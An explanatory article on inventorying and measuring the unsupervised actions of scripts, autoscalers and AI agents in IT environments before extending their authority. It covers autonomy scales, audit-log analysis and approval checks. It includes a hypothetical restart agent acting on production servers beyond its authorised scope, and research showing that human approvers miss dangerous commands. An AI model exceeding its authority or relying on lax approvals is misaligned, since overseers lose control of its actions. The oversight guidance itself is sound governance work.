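# Baselining what automated systems already do without supervision before extending their authority

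## What counts as an unsupervised action in an IT environment

An organisation's IT environment consists of the servers, networks, applications, accounts and devices that its staff depend on. Software changes that environment constantly, often without anyone approving each change. For example, a script deletes old log files, a cloud service adds machines when traffic rises, and a security tool disconnects an infected laptop from the network. Some of this automation is decades old. AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal, are newer, and they have made IT departments think harder about how much software should do alone. One proposal is to begin with baselining, which means identifying and measuring what existing software already does without supervision before giving any of it more authority.

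### One restart, four arrangements

Suppose a web server has stopped responding and a restart will probably fix it. A restart is among the most routine changes, but it disconnects anyone using the server, loses any data held only in memory, and can destroy evidence if an intruder caused the problem.

In the oldest arrangement, an engineer receives an alert, logs in, checks that no payment run is in progress and types the restart command. In a newer one, monitoring software detects the failure, prepares the restart and posts a request in the team's chat channel, then carries out the restart when the engineer presses a button. The engineer now spends only ten seconds deciding whether to approve the restart, and the quality of her decision depends on how much relevant information the request contains.

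A team that no longer wants to approve each restart might let the software restart a web server by itself if at least three others are healthy and the server has not restarted twice in the past hour. Otherwise, the software pages an engineer. The team might instead drop these conditions, let the software restart any server it diagnoses as faulty, and read the list of restarts the next morning.

The command is identical each time, but the cases differ in whether a person decided on this particular restart before it happened. She did when she typed the command and, more hastily, when she pressed the button. When the restart ran under the conditions, she had decided only about restarts in general, perhaps months earlier. With the morning review, she judged the restart after the server was already back up.

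An action is one operation by software that reads, changes, sends, spends or deletes something in an IT environment. It is unsupervised if no person decides on or approves that particular instance before it takes effect. A nightly job is therefore unsupervised even though a person wrote and scheduled it, because nobody decides each night whether to run it.

An action type is a group of actions that do similar things and would be similarly serious if they went wrong, such as "restart a web server" or "unlock a user account". How serious a mistake would be depends largely on blast radius (how much one wrong action can harm before someone stops it) and reversibility (whether, how fast and how completely someone can undo it).

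*Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a survey of 1,500 IT professionals in six countries, in which 47% reported AI restarting services or processes autonomously, 50% reported AI isolating risky devices, and 46% reported AI applying patches or fixes. The figures deserve some caution because the survey came from Ivanti (2026), which sells IT management and security software and has an interest in the trend.

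### What software can do, may do and does

Permission is what a system's access technically allows it to do. Software holds that access through a workload identity, also called a non-human identity, which is an account or credential used by a program rather than a person. Authority is what the organisation has decided the system may do without asking. Behaviour is what the system actually does, and the usual evidence for it is the audit log, which records which identity did what, to which resource, and when.

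An imaginary retailer uses an agent to restart servers. The agent's account has permission to restart all 400 of the company's servers, because whoever created the account copied a senior engineer's rights, but written policy gives the agent authority to restart only the 60 test servers. The audit log for March shows 212 restarts. Nine were on production servers, which take customers' orders, and so were outside the agent's authority. No alarm sounded because a server accepts a command from any account with permission to give it.

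In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) calls a policy confining an AI system to development machines meaningless if the system has access to production and no mechanism stops it from acting there. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

The opposite mismatch can also occur, when a policy authorises a tool to install patches but the tool's account lacks the rights. The job may then fail, or an engineer may work around the problem by giving the tool her own password, after which the log attributes the software's actions to her.

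An inventory lists the automated systems and, for each one, the action types it performs, the access it holds and who owns it. A baseline is the inventory plus measurements, over a stated period, of how often each action type runs, how often it runs unsupervised, and with what results. One line of the retailer's baseline might show 212 server restarts in March, all unsupervised, of which nine were outside authority and 14 were followed by a second restart of the same machine within the hour. Security teams also use the term "configuration baseline" for a machine's approved settings, which specify how it should be set up and don't record what software has done to it.

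### The main kinds of automation

The simplest unsupervised actions are scheduled scripts, which are short programs that run at set times, such as a job that copies a database every night. Autoscalers add and remove computing capacity as load changes. The standard one in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines, multiplies the number of running copies of an application by the ratio of measured load to target load and rounds up. If four copies are running at 90% load against a target of 60%, it adds two more without anyone approving them or their cost.

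Controllers repeatedly compare a system's actual state with an engineer's written description of the desired state, and correct any difference. If the description calls for five copies of a program and one crashes, the controller starts another. It does the same if an engineer stops a copy by hand without changing the description.

Automatic patching tools install software updates, usually during agreed quiet hours, and often restart the machine afterwards. Security playbooks are prepared sequences of steps that an alert triggers, such as disconnecting a laptop, disabling its owner's account and opening a ticket. Software robots, which vendors call robotic process automation, operate other applications through their screens as a clerk would, for example by copying figures from invoices into an accounts system.

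AI agents are harder to define. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports no widely accepted definition and compares OpenAI's with Anthropic's. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which would arguably include a good backup script. Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs its own process and tool use, which excludes the script. The narrower definition is more useful for taking stock of automation, because an agent's behaviour is hard to list in advance when it chooses its own steps.

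In the position paper *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026) describe the same distinction as one between automated and autonomous systems. The designers of an automated system define beforehand every decision it can make, so it may have to halt or wait for human input in a situation they did not foresee. An autonomous system observes its surroundings, evaluates options and acts, and it may follow a series of steps that no designer specified.

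A fixed rule might restart the web server after three failed health checks. An agent whose goal is to get the website working again might read the logs, find a full disk and delete temporary files without restarting anything. The next week, it might respond to the same symptom by changing a configuration setting.

An engineer compiling an inventory of unsupervised actions can read a script and list the types of action it contains, but an agent has no equivalent text. Its permissions limit what it could do, and its audit log records only what it has done so far.

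Fixed rules can be unsafe even when they are easy to read. Some rule-based software halts when something goes wrong, but plenty carries on. For example, a restart rule with no cap will restart a server with a corrupt disk all night. Rule-based software and agents can also be combined. Dumas and colleagues expect agents to work partly by triggering scripts and software robots, so an agent may choose an action that an old script then performs under its own account.

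### Five levels of autonomy

An autonomy level is how much a system may do before a person must act. The five levels used here come from the Security Autonomy Matrix, a planning table that the security specialist Lenny Zeltser published through the training organisation SANS. At the manual level, a person does all the work. At the advisory level, the software recommends an action and a person carries it out. At the supervised level, the software acts only after a person approves the action. At the conditional level, the software acts within set limits and a person handles the exceptions. At the independent level, the software acts on its own and a person audits its actions afterwards.

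The four restarts were manual, supervised, conditional and independent. An advisory tool would have recommended the restart and left the engineer to carry it out. Zeltser considers the step from supervised to conditional the biggest jump in authority, and unsupervised action begins there. He assigns levels to classes of action (read, write, send, spend, delete), so one agent may read mailboxes on its own but need a person's approval for each deletion.

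Scales like this go back to the 1970s, when the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human altogether. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) turned the idea into a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They split a task into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, monitoring software may collect and analyse every server's data without help while a person still decides whether to restart a server.

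A single scale hides this and encourages the assumption that more automation must mean less human control, as STS Roundtable argues. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected. The scales line up roughly as follows.

| Level | Who decides on the single action | Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels | Reavis's levels |
|---|---|---|---|
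| Manual | A person, unaided | 1 | none |
| Advisory | A person, on the software's advice | 2 to 4 | 0 |
| Supervised | A person, by approving it | 5 | 1 |
| Conditional | The software, within limits | no close match | 3 |
| Independent | The software | 7 and above | 4 |

At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, the computer gives a person a limited time to object and then goes ahead. Silence is not approval, so an action that proceeds because the engineer was away is unsupervised.

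At Reavis's level 2, a person approves a whole plan and the AI system carries out its steps, perhaps dozens of them. The person has approved every change if the plan lists them all, but most of the resulting actions are unsupervised if the plan only names a goal. Confusingly, Reavis labels this level "supervised". He considers level 5, at which a system sets its own goals, unsuitable for companies today.

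### Approval once, in advance

IT departments had a way of authorising unsupervised work long before AI agents. Under ITIL, the best-known body of guidance on IT service management, normal changes go through assessment and approval each time, and emergency changes take a faster route. A standard change is a low-risk, well-understood type of change that the organisation approves once, with a written procedure and a risk assessment, after which staff carry out each instance without seeking approval again. Replacing a failed disk and restarting a web server are typical examples. If someone alters the procedure, the organisation needs to review the approval.

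The approval for a standard change authorises a type of action, not each instance of it. An engineer who performs the change still supervises it, because she decides to do it now, on this machine. When her department hands the same procedure to software, the software has the same authority, but nobody supervises the action. An unsupervised action can therefore be authorised. But the risk assessment may have assumed that a person would perform the change and notice if something looked wrong, and it is easy to automate the procedure without revisiting that assumption.

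### How far organisations say they have gone

In October 2026 the monitoring-software company Riverbed published a survey of 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight* that 90% of organisations wanted to use agentic AI to support autonomous IT operations. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents said their organisation was reluctant to let AI make operational decisions without human approval. On average, 19% of IT operations were automated.

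The 90% and 77% figures conflict less than they seem to. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* reports that most respondents wanted AI to propose workflows while people oversee the key decisions. This arrangement is closer to the supervised level than to independent action. Only 21% expected full autonomy within a year.

The 19% figure is less reliable. ITPro's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* presents it as the share of organisations running automated IT operations, while Lagonsin and Help Net Security present it as the share of the average organisation's operations that are automated, which seems likelier. Either way, it is the respondents' own estimate, and it must depend heavily on whether they counted nightly scripts and autoscalers as automation, so a company whose controllers restart failed programs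 hundreds of times a day could still have answered "a fifth".

Other surveys suggest that hesitation and unsupervised action coexist. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 managers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that between 54% and 59%, depending on the category of AI, said their teams' systems can act within defined rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval. The question combines the conditional and independent levels, and it measures what managers believe their systems can do rather than what the systems did.

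Another monitoring company, Dynatrace, surveyed 919 senior leaders in late 2025 and found that a person verifies 69% of agentic AI decisions. Some of that verification may happen after the agent has acted, so the figure does not show what share of decisions are supervised. In the same survey, 45% said they had difficulty defining when agents should act autonomously and when they need human approval.

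An organisation in Riverbed's hesitant 77% can still have an agent restarting its servers at night, particularly if the people who hesitate didn't set the agent up. Practitioners disagree about what such an organisation should do first. Some think it should inventory and measure what its software already does unsupervised, and extend no authority until it has that baseline. Others think it should start by setting limits and enforcing them technically, because a limit that holds will contain even software whose behaviour nobody has measured. A third group thinks it should extend a system's authority one action type at a time, after the system has built up a good record in trials where a person still approves each action.

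## The case for taking stock before extending authority

People who want a baseline first usually give four reasons. An organisation cannot tell how far it is extending a system's authority unless it knows how much the system already has. It cannot measure the effect of the extension without a record of what happened before. A new system will encounter automation that is already running. Finally, nobody can take responsibility for actions the organisation doesn't know about. Each reason requires a different amount of stocktaking, and some of that work could wait until after the extension.

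### How far an extension goes

Managers at the imaginary retailer propose to let the restart agent work on 20 production servers, which take customers' orders, as well as the 60 test servers. The audit log for March already shows nine restarts on production servers. If all nine were on those 20 machines, the managers would mostly be formalizing what the agent already does. If they were elsewhere, the agent has been working outside both the old limits and the new ones, which is a more urgent problem than the proposal.

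Other software can also obscure what already happens without supervision. Suppose the retailer gives a new agent authority to unlock user accounts, but for years a forgotten script has been unlocking every locked account after 30 minutes. Anyone who waited that long could already get back in without a check. The managers therefore overestimate the safeguard they give up when a person no longer checks each request.

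The managers could still write a complete instruction without knowing any of this. An engineer could enforce "The agent may restart these 80 servers, at most three times an hour" whatever happened in March. The managers need the starting point only to say how much is changing, which matters when someone seeks approval for an extension by calling it modest. To check that claim, they need to find out what already performs that type of action on those machines, but they don't need to count everything else the company's software does.

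### Something to compare with

In March, 14 of the agent's 212 restarts, or 6.6%, were followed by a second restart of the same machine within the hour, which suggests the first had not worked. Suppose the retailer then lets the agent act on weaker evidence of a fault, and in April the figure is 24 out of 240, or 10%. Anyone without the March figure could not tell whether 10% was better or worse than before.

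But the March figure could also be misleading. If the retailer released a faulty version of its website software in April, more restarts would fail under any rule. A better test would apply the new rule to a random half of the servers and keep the old rule on the rest. If 11% of restarts failed on the servers with the old rule, the new rule probably wasn't the cause. That test requires only a count of the results in both halves, with no measurements from before April.

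An organisation with only one payroll system or main firewall cannot split it at random, so the period before the change may be the only comparison available. The figures can be compiled afterwards if the logs survive. The organisation loses this comparison if a system overwrites its logs after 30 days, or if several programs share an account and the logs don't show which one acted. For this comparison, it only has to preserve usable records of the old arrangement, but analysing them before the change shows whether they are good enough while there is still time to improve them.

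Some decisions need no comparison. If the retailer will not tolerate even one wrongly deleted customer record, it can judge an agent against that standard without knowing how many records its staff used to delete by mistake.

### Software that acts on the same things

Suppose the retailer's website runs as six copies at 60% load, which is the autoscaler's target. A new cost-saving agent has authority to remove copies whenever load is below 70%, and it removes two. Load on the remaining four rises to 90%, so the autoscaler adds two back. Load returns to 60%, and the agent removes two again.

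An agent and an autoscaler managing the same website could interfere with each other all day. Customers would get a slow website every few minutes, even though both systems stayed within their authority and both logs recorded successful actions. Testing the agent on a copy of the website without the autoscaler would not reveal the problem.

Government security agencies worry about the same kind of failure. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, security risks in agentic systems often come from interactions between components rather than from a flaw in one component. In one of its scenarios, an organisation checks a procurement agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool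 in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. A baseline taken at deployment would have missed that reliance, so an organisation has to keep its baseline up to date.

Unknown dependencies also make it hard to tell whether an action is safe. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has proposed a way of rating the risk of defensive actions so that organisations can automate the least risky first. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, David Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, calls for more research on how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk. He suggests, for example, using AI to analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect. Blocking a route that looks unused in a month of logs could stop a job that runs once a quarter.

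Of the four arguments, this one comes closest to showing that a baseline is strictly necessary, because nobody can predict a collision with software they don't know exists. But an inventory only lists systems. With forty systems, someone still has to work out which of the 780 possible pairs use the same resources and what would happen as a result. The agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for unsafe interactions across a whole system, including the people in it.

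Second, the retailer could avoid some collisions without finding the other software first. It could remove every account's right to change the number of website copies, except the new agent's. Any forgotten program that tried to change the number would then fail, which would reveal it. This is an easy way to find automation on a test server, but it would be reckless on a payroll system.

### Answering for what software does

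The NCSC's *Shadow IT* (2023) covers devices and services that staff use for work but the organisation has no record of. Any of these could pose no risk or a critical one, and the NCSC calls the risk unmanaged because the organisation can't tell which. In September 2026 the centre applied the same reasoning to AI tools that employees use without approval, writing, "You cannot manage what you do not know" (quoted in ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*).

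The principle is sound, but "answer for" can mean either being held responsible for an action or being able to explain and correct it. If a forgotten script deletes a customer's order, the customer will hold the retailer responsible whether or not anyone there knew about the script. But the retailer can't explain the deletion, prevent another or tell someone to fix the script without an inventory that names an owner for each system. It could manage without knowing how often each system runs.

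The retailer would need such an inventory even if it never extended any system's authority, which weakens the argument for completing it before an extension. Extending authority can make actions harder to attribute. If the new agent shares an account with a forgotten script, an investigator can't tell which of them deleted the order. But the retailer can solve that by giving the agent its own account, without first finding the script. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that developers give every agent a distinct identity with its own keys.

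Accountability requires that a system gaining authority have its own identity, a record of its actions, an owner, and someone able to stop it. The NCSC similarly advises in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does. British ministers are preparing proposals that could legally require some organisations to monitor their agents' actions and preserve evidence after an incident. The measures would still need consultation and Parliament's approval, according to LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI*.

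### One agent on an isolated machine

Suppose the retailer keeps one machine for trying out new software, with no network connection, no passwords that work elsewhere and only invented customer records. An engineer restores it from a saved copy every morning. An agent runs tests there and asks before changing anything. The managers want to let the agent delete files, change settings and reinstall programs without asking. Nobody has listed the automation on the company's 400 servers.

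The managers can reasonably agree, because the worst likely result is a lost day of testing and a full list of what runs elsewhere would not change the decision. Extending authority therefore does not always require a baseline of the whole environment.

But the managers did have to know about that one machine, including what data it held, how it connected to anything else, what other software ran on it and who used the results. They had, in effect, a local baseline, which covers the resources one system can reach and any other software that changes or depends on those resources. An environment-wide baseline covers all the automated systems an organisation runs.

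People easily forget the software that depends on a resource. Suppose the test machine has a network connection but accepts only incoming requests, so the agent can't reach the live website. A forgotten job on another server could still collect files from the test machine every night and install them on the live website. To prevent this, the managers would have to know about that job or block incoming requests as well.

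Few real agents are so confined. An agent that uses a commercial AI model over the internet needs at least one outside connection. DIGIT reports that the NCSC's interim advice on running agents grades network restrictions in four levels, from unrestricted access to no external access with the AI model hosted locally. The advice also proposes a similar scale for separating an agent from other work on the same hardware, and warns that an agent might find and exploit a weakness in the controls. The looser these controls are, the more of an agent's surroundings a local baseline has to cover.

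A local baseline has to cover everything the system has permission to do, even where that exceeds its authority. The retailer's restart agent has authority over 60 servers but permission to restart 400, so its local baseline has to cover all 400. Removing its access to the 340 servers outside its authority would cut the number to examine by 85%. If an agent has administrator's rights everywhere, its local baseline is the same as the environment-wide one. An organisation that wants to extend authority soon can therefore reduce the stocktaking by first removing access the system doesn't need.

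### Who asks for an inventory, and of what

The organisations that people cite in support of a baseline mostly ask for something narrower. The NCSC's warning about unknown AI concerns tools that employees adopt without approval, and the centre does not expect a complete list. Chismon says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". He recommends open discussion with staff about the tools they want and clear rules for using them safely. In its advice on shadow IT, the centre also warns against blaming employees, because their colleagues will then hide what they use. The same advice applies to an engineer with a few unapproved scripts.

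The six agencies' joint guidance calls for a trusted registry of agents. An organisation should periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running and deny access to any that are not listed. But the guidance's appendix of prerequisites for introducing agents does not include an inventory of existing automation. The prerequisites are mostly limits, such as minimal access and credentials that expire when a job ends, along with threat modelling and rehearsed incident plans. The closest item to a baseline is advice to include only components whose owner fully understands them and the processes they may trigger.

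The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Govern 1.6 of the framework calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities. NIST expects most users to put the framework's governance measures in place before assessing particular systems, so the inventory comes early. But the provision covers only AI systems, so a company could follow it fully and never list its nightly scripts or autoscalers, even though a new agent may conflict with them.

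Bromiley's July 2026 SANS white paper on AI agents in network operations, *AI + Network Control*, describes governance, visibility and control as three disciplines that organisations must develop. SANS's summary presents them together as a foundation, which is a weaker claim than saying visibility must come first. AlgoSec, which sells software for mapping and managing network security rules, sponsored the paper and stands to gain if companies decide they need more visibility.

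A separate SANS checklist on readiness for attacks by AI agents makes the case more directly by including "a baseline of what your own automation normally does", so that hostile automation stands out. This is a good reason to measure before a new agent is running, because the agent's mistakes will otherwise become part of what counts as normal. The baseline also needs to cover the whole environment, since an intruder may turn up anywhere.

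### The precedent in finance

Banks have had to keep inventories of automated decision-making for years. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Algorithmic trading* (SS5/18, 2018) sets out what the Bank of England's supervisory arm expects of firms whose software trades without a person placing each order. According to FinanceFeeds' summary, a firm should keep a single, comprehensive inventory of its trading algorithms and another of its risk controls. Under the statement, which was still in the Authority's rulebook in October 2025, the firm must also decide who owns the inventories, who ensures they are accurate and who is responsible for the kill switches.

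The Prudential Regulation Authority made some minor changes after consultation. Its draft had asked for the inventories to be "immediately available" to everyone responsible for overseeing algorithmic trading, and one of these changes removed the word "immediately".

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the models that US banks use for purposes such as pricing loans and estimating losses. It asked banks to keep an inventory recording each model's purpose, its actual or expected use, any restrictions and whether it was working properly. Individual departments could keep their own inventories, but someone had to maintain one for the whole firm so that the bank could judge its total model risk. These two levels resemble local and environment-wide baselines, and they suggest a reason for having both. A department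 can assess its own model, but only someone with the firm-wide inventory can notice that five departments depend on the same faulty data.

These rules show that supervisors considered firm-wide inventories practical and worth the cost, but not that the inventories reduced losses. The British statement also expects firms to review and approve algorithms, so a firm can list a new algorithm when it comes up for approval. A script that deletes old log files may never have gone through approval, since any engineer with an account on a server can usually schedule one. An IT department that wants a similar inventory therefore has to search for much of what belongs in it.

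## How existing unsupervised actions are found and recorded

Engineers can find existing automation by checking lists where jobs must be declared before they run, such as a scheduler's. These lists include jobs that have not run for months, which recent audit logs miss. Engineers can also trace changes recorded in audit logs back to whatever made them, which can uncover programs that nobody registered.

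### Collecting what people have declared

Schedulers are a good place to begin. On a Linux server, each user can have a separate list of timed jobs, so an engineer has to read every user's list as well as the administrator's. Deployment pipelines, which test and install new versions of software, usually keep their steps in files beside the source code. Workflow tools, patching tools, security playbooks and software robots tend to have a console that lists which automations are switched on. Autoscalers and controllers take their instructions from configuration files.

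For each entry, the engineer notes what starts the job, which account it uses and which of its steps change anything. She also checks when it last ran, because a listed job may have been failing for years. The same work can appear in several registers, for instance when a scheduler starts a pipeline that calls a playbook. The imaginary retailer counts a job as one automation if an engineer could switch it off without stopping anything else. Without a rule like this, its totals would depend on how many registers it read.

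AI agents are beginning to get their own registries. According to Microsoft's *Migrate agent-candidate workloads to agent identities*, agents built with certain Microsoft products, such as Copilot Studio, can enter the company's registry automatically. Agents from other platforms, including those that engineers write themselves, appear only if someone registers them.

Account directories are another useful record. *Establish and Maintain an Inventory of Service Accounts*, a safeguard from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, covers service accounts, a common kind of workload identity. It calls for a review at least quarterly to confirm that every active service account is authorised. To check this, an assessor extracts the current service accounts from the systems that manage logins and compares them with the organisation's own list. The comparison reveals unlisted accounts,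 but it shows little about what each account does and misses scripts that run under an employee's own login.

### Working back from the audit log

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, records requests to its services in an audit log called CloudTrail. If the retailer's servers run on AWS, the log will contain an event for each request to restart one, whether a person or a program made it. An engineer can turn these events into a list of automations in three steps.

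She first keeps only the events that changed something. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, the `readOnly` field is false for operations that write and true for those that only read. She sets aside requests that returned an error, though these are worth checking separately because they can reveal a program that attempts a change every night and fails.

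She then groups the remaining events by identity. Software on AWS often assumes a role, a set of permissions that comes with temporary credentials. The identifier for such a request includes a session name that can change each time the role is assumed, so grouping by that identifier could make one program look like hundreds. Grouping by the role that issued the session avoids this.

Last, she separates people from workload identities. No field records whether a person chose the action, so she has to combine several clues. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes most of them.

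| Field | What it records | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | The kind of identity, such as a user, an assumed role or an AWS service | A service points to software; a role could be either |
| `sessionIssuer` | The role or user behind temporary credentials | Which sessions belong together |
| `invokedBy` | The AWS service that made the request, such as its autoscaler | Software made this request, though a person may have prompted it |
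| `inScopeOf` | The resource that the request relates to, such as a small program running on AWS | Which program to look for |
| `sourceIdentity` | The original user behind an assumed role | Who started the session, if an administrator has set this up |
| `mfaAuthenticated` | Whether the user logged in with a second factor, such as a phone | A person was probably present at login |
| `userAgent` and `sourceIPAddress` | The tool that sent the request, and from where | Whether it came from a browser or a script |

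Several of these clues can mislead. When a person presses one button in an AWS service, the service may make a series of requests for her, all marked with `invokedBy` even though a person started them. A second factor shows at most that someone was present when the session began, and a script may have used the session for hours afterwards.

Suppose the retailer's engineer groups March's successful restarts in this way. She finds 212 under the restart agent's role, as before, and 43 more under the role her colleagues use. Thirty-one of the 43 came from the same address at 03:15, one on each night of the month. A colleague has evidently scheduled a restart under his own login, which leaves only 12 restarts that people may have made by hand.

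Microsoft's identity service, Entra, logs sign-ins by applications separately from sign-ins by people, and keeps another log for accounts whose credentials Microsoft manages. A sign-in shows only that a program gained access, so an engineer still has to check other logs to find out what it changed.

A cloud provider's log also covers only the provider's own services. A script that deletes old files from a server's disk makes no request to AWS, so its work will appear in that server's own logs, if it appears anywhere. AWS records some events, including the deletion of individual files from storage, only if the organisation turns that recording on. The engineer should therefore note which logs she searched and what each one covers, because an automation's absence from a log means little if the log could not have recorded it.

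### Finding the identities that behave like agents

Microsoft now gives AI agents a separate type of identity, but many organisations had already built programs that act on their own. Microsoft's *Inventory workload identities with agent-like behavior* describes how to find these programs. It lists four signs: the program operates autonomously, has access to sensitive resources, communicates across several services, and holds permissions that are elevated or never expire.

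The type of account also helps indicate whether it qualifies. Some accounts belong to a single resource, such as one virtual server, and are deleted with it. Microsoft considers these less likely to qualify than accounts with broad access that several resources share.

Next, Microsoft's *Triage workload identities as agent candidates* recommends sorting the identities into three groups. Programs that work across security boundaries or hold privileged permissions are candidates for agent identities. Programs confined to one resource, with few permissions, may be better left as they are. Identities that nobody uses any more should be removed.

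This guidance helps decide where to look first, but it mostly identifies risk. A nightly program that backs up every company database would show all four signs without containing any AI, while an agent that rewrites one server's settings might show only the first. Finding out which programs choose their own steps requires opening them and checking whether they call an AI model. The guidance is also meant to support migration to a Microsoft product, so it can leave narrow programs alone. A baseline has to include them because a narrow program can still undo an agent's work on the same server.

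Once an organisation has moved its agents, Microsoft's logs identify their actions with a property called `agentType`, but still list them under the older headings for applications, service accounts or users. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing filters and alerts don't recognise these labels, so they will miss agents until someone updates them.

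Semperis, which sells identity security software, points out that agents created in Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry before the new agent identities existed appear as ordinary application accounts. A search for the agent label will presumably miss them, so it should only supplement the search by behaviour.

### Software that hides behind another name

The regular timing of the retailer's 03:15 restart showed that software was acting under a person's account. According to SANS, service accounts usually have one function, one timing pattern and a small set of requests from consistent addresses, while people keep a schedule and have physical limits. Agents fit neither description. An agent on an engineer's laptop may work during her office hours, from her address and with her credentials, doing something different each day.

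AWS has a partial remedy for agents that reach it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The MCP servers that AWS runs mark each request that passes through them, so access rules can treat the agent's requests differently from the engineer's even though both use her permissions. The log also records the agent's calls to the servers' tools. Requests that go through an organisation's own MCP server aren't marked automatically. For agents that use one, the engineer's account of what she has installed may be the best evidence available.

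Some programs are designed to act in someone else's name. Microsoft distinguishes agents that use a signed-in user's permissions from those that use their own identity. In a sample record for an ordinary website, Microsoft describes a service account that queries the personnel databases while impersonating whoever is using the site. An investigator who read only the databases' logs could conclude that employees had made those queries themselves.

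When several programs share credentials, their actions appear under one account name. An engineer can often separate them by tool, source address and timing. If two scripts run on the same server with the same tool, she may have to read the scripts or pause one and see which events stop. Microsoft recommends mapping each service account to a particular service, application or script and avoiding accounts with several uses. Until each program has its own account, the engineer can accurately record only that an action came from one of the scripts known to use the shared account, or possibly from another program.

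Automation inside purchased services is harder to see because much of it runs on the supplier's computers. When a supplier works inside the customer's AWS account through temporary delegated access, CloudTrail records the supplier's account number in a field called `invokedByDelegate`. This field identifies the supplier but doesn't show whether an employee or software made the change. Microsoft has a log of sign-ins by its own service accounts, available in preview.

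Neither log covers what happens wholly inside the supplier's product. If the retailer's recruitment service deletes applicants' files after a year, the retailer will learn of it from the service's settings, its activity log or the contract. Someone therefore has to ask each supplier on the list what its product, including any recently added AI features, changes without being told to. *Govern the Inventory of AI Agents*, published by the International Foundation for Information Technology (IF4IT), recommends recording whether each agent came from a supplier or was built in-house.

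### Deciding whether a person supervised the action

Once the engineer knows which software made a change, she still has to find out whether anyone approved it. NHI Mgmt Group's *How can organisations tell whether support automation is still under human control?* treats a workflow as under human control only if sensitive actions require a person's approval, the system enforces that requirement at runtime, and the logs prove that approval came before the action. The group specialises in workload identities, and its test is advice rather than a recognised standard, but it works well for single events.

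The retailer's chat tool asks an engineer to approve each restart, as the written procedure requires, but it may be set to restart the server anyway if nobody responds within ten minutes. NHI Mgmt Group suggests checking whether an automation can finish a case when no reviewer is available. The retailer can do this by triggering a request on a test server and leaving it unanswered. It should repeat the test with the out-of-hours settings, since the group warns that some systems have fallback paths without a human check.

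The evidence for the third condition is often split between systems. The chat tool holds the approval and CloudTrail holds the restart, so someone has to match them by request number, server and time. CloudTrail records when a request was completed, which is slightly later than when the system received it. If the restart was completed before the engineer pressed the approval button, nobody supervised it, though a difference of one second may only mean that the clocks are out of sync. The approval must also name the server that was restarted, because permission to restart one machine doesn't cover another.

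Some events will have no surviving approval record, and these need a separate category. Counting them as unsupervised, even as a precaution, can lead managers to overestimate how much already happens without approval, so a proposal to remove the approval step will look like a smaller change than it is. Counting them as supervised would make the present safeguards look stronger than they are.

Outsiders have even less evidence about which actions are supervised. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and found that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic's model, Claude, classified each action in isolation, and the company acknowledges that it cannot see reviews that happen later in a customer's systems. A person can also be involved in some way without approving the action.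 An organisation studying its own software can check the settings and approval records directly.

An inventory that relies on a product's manual can list unsupervised actions as supervised, because users change the settings. Claude Code, a coding agent, could be set to ask before running each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point either turned these requests off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

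In the new default mode, a second piece of software checks each command in place of the user. Such a command might reasonably be logged as "approved", but it is unsupervised because no person decided on it. In Anthropic's tests, the automatic check stopped far more harmful commands than people did, so being unsupervised doesn't make a command more dangerous.

### Approvals that are too quick to be reviews

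People can also approve actions without considering them. Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests to run individual commands. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they read plans more carefully.

In a more direct test, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with its automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live website. Even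 so, the decline during a session is a good reason to doubt approvals from someone who has already answered fifty requests that day.

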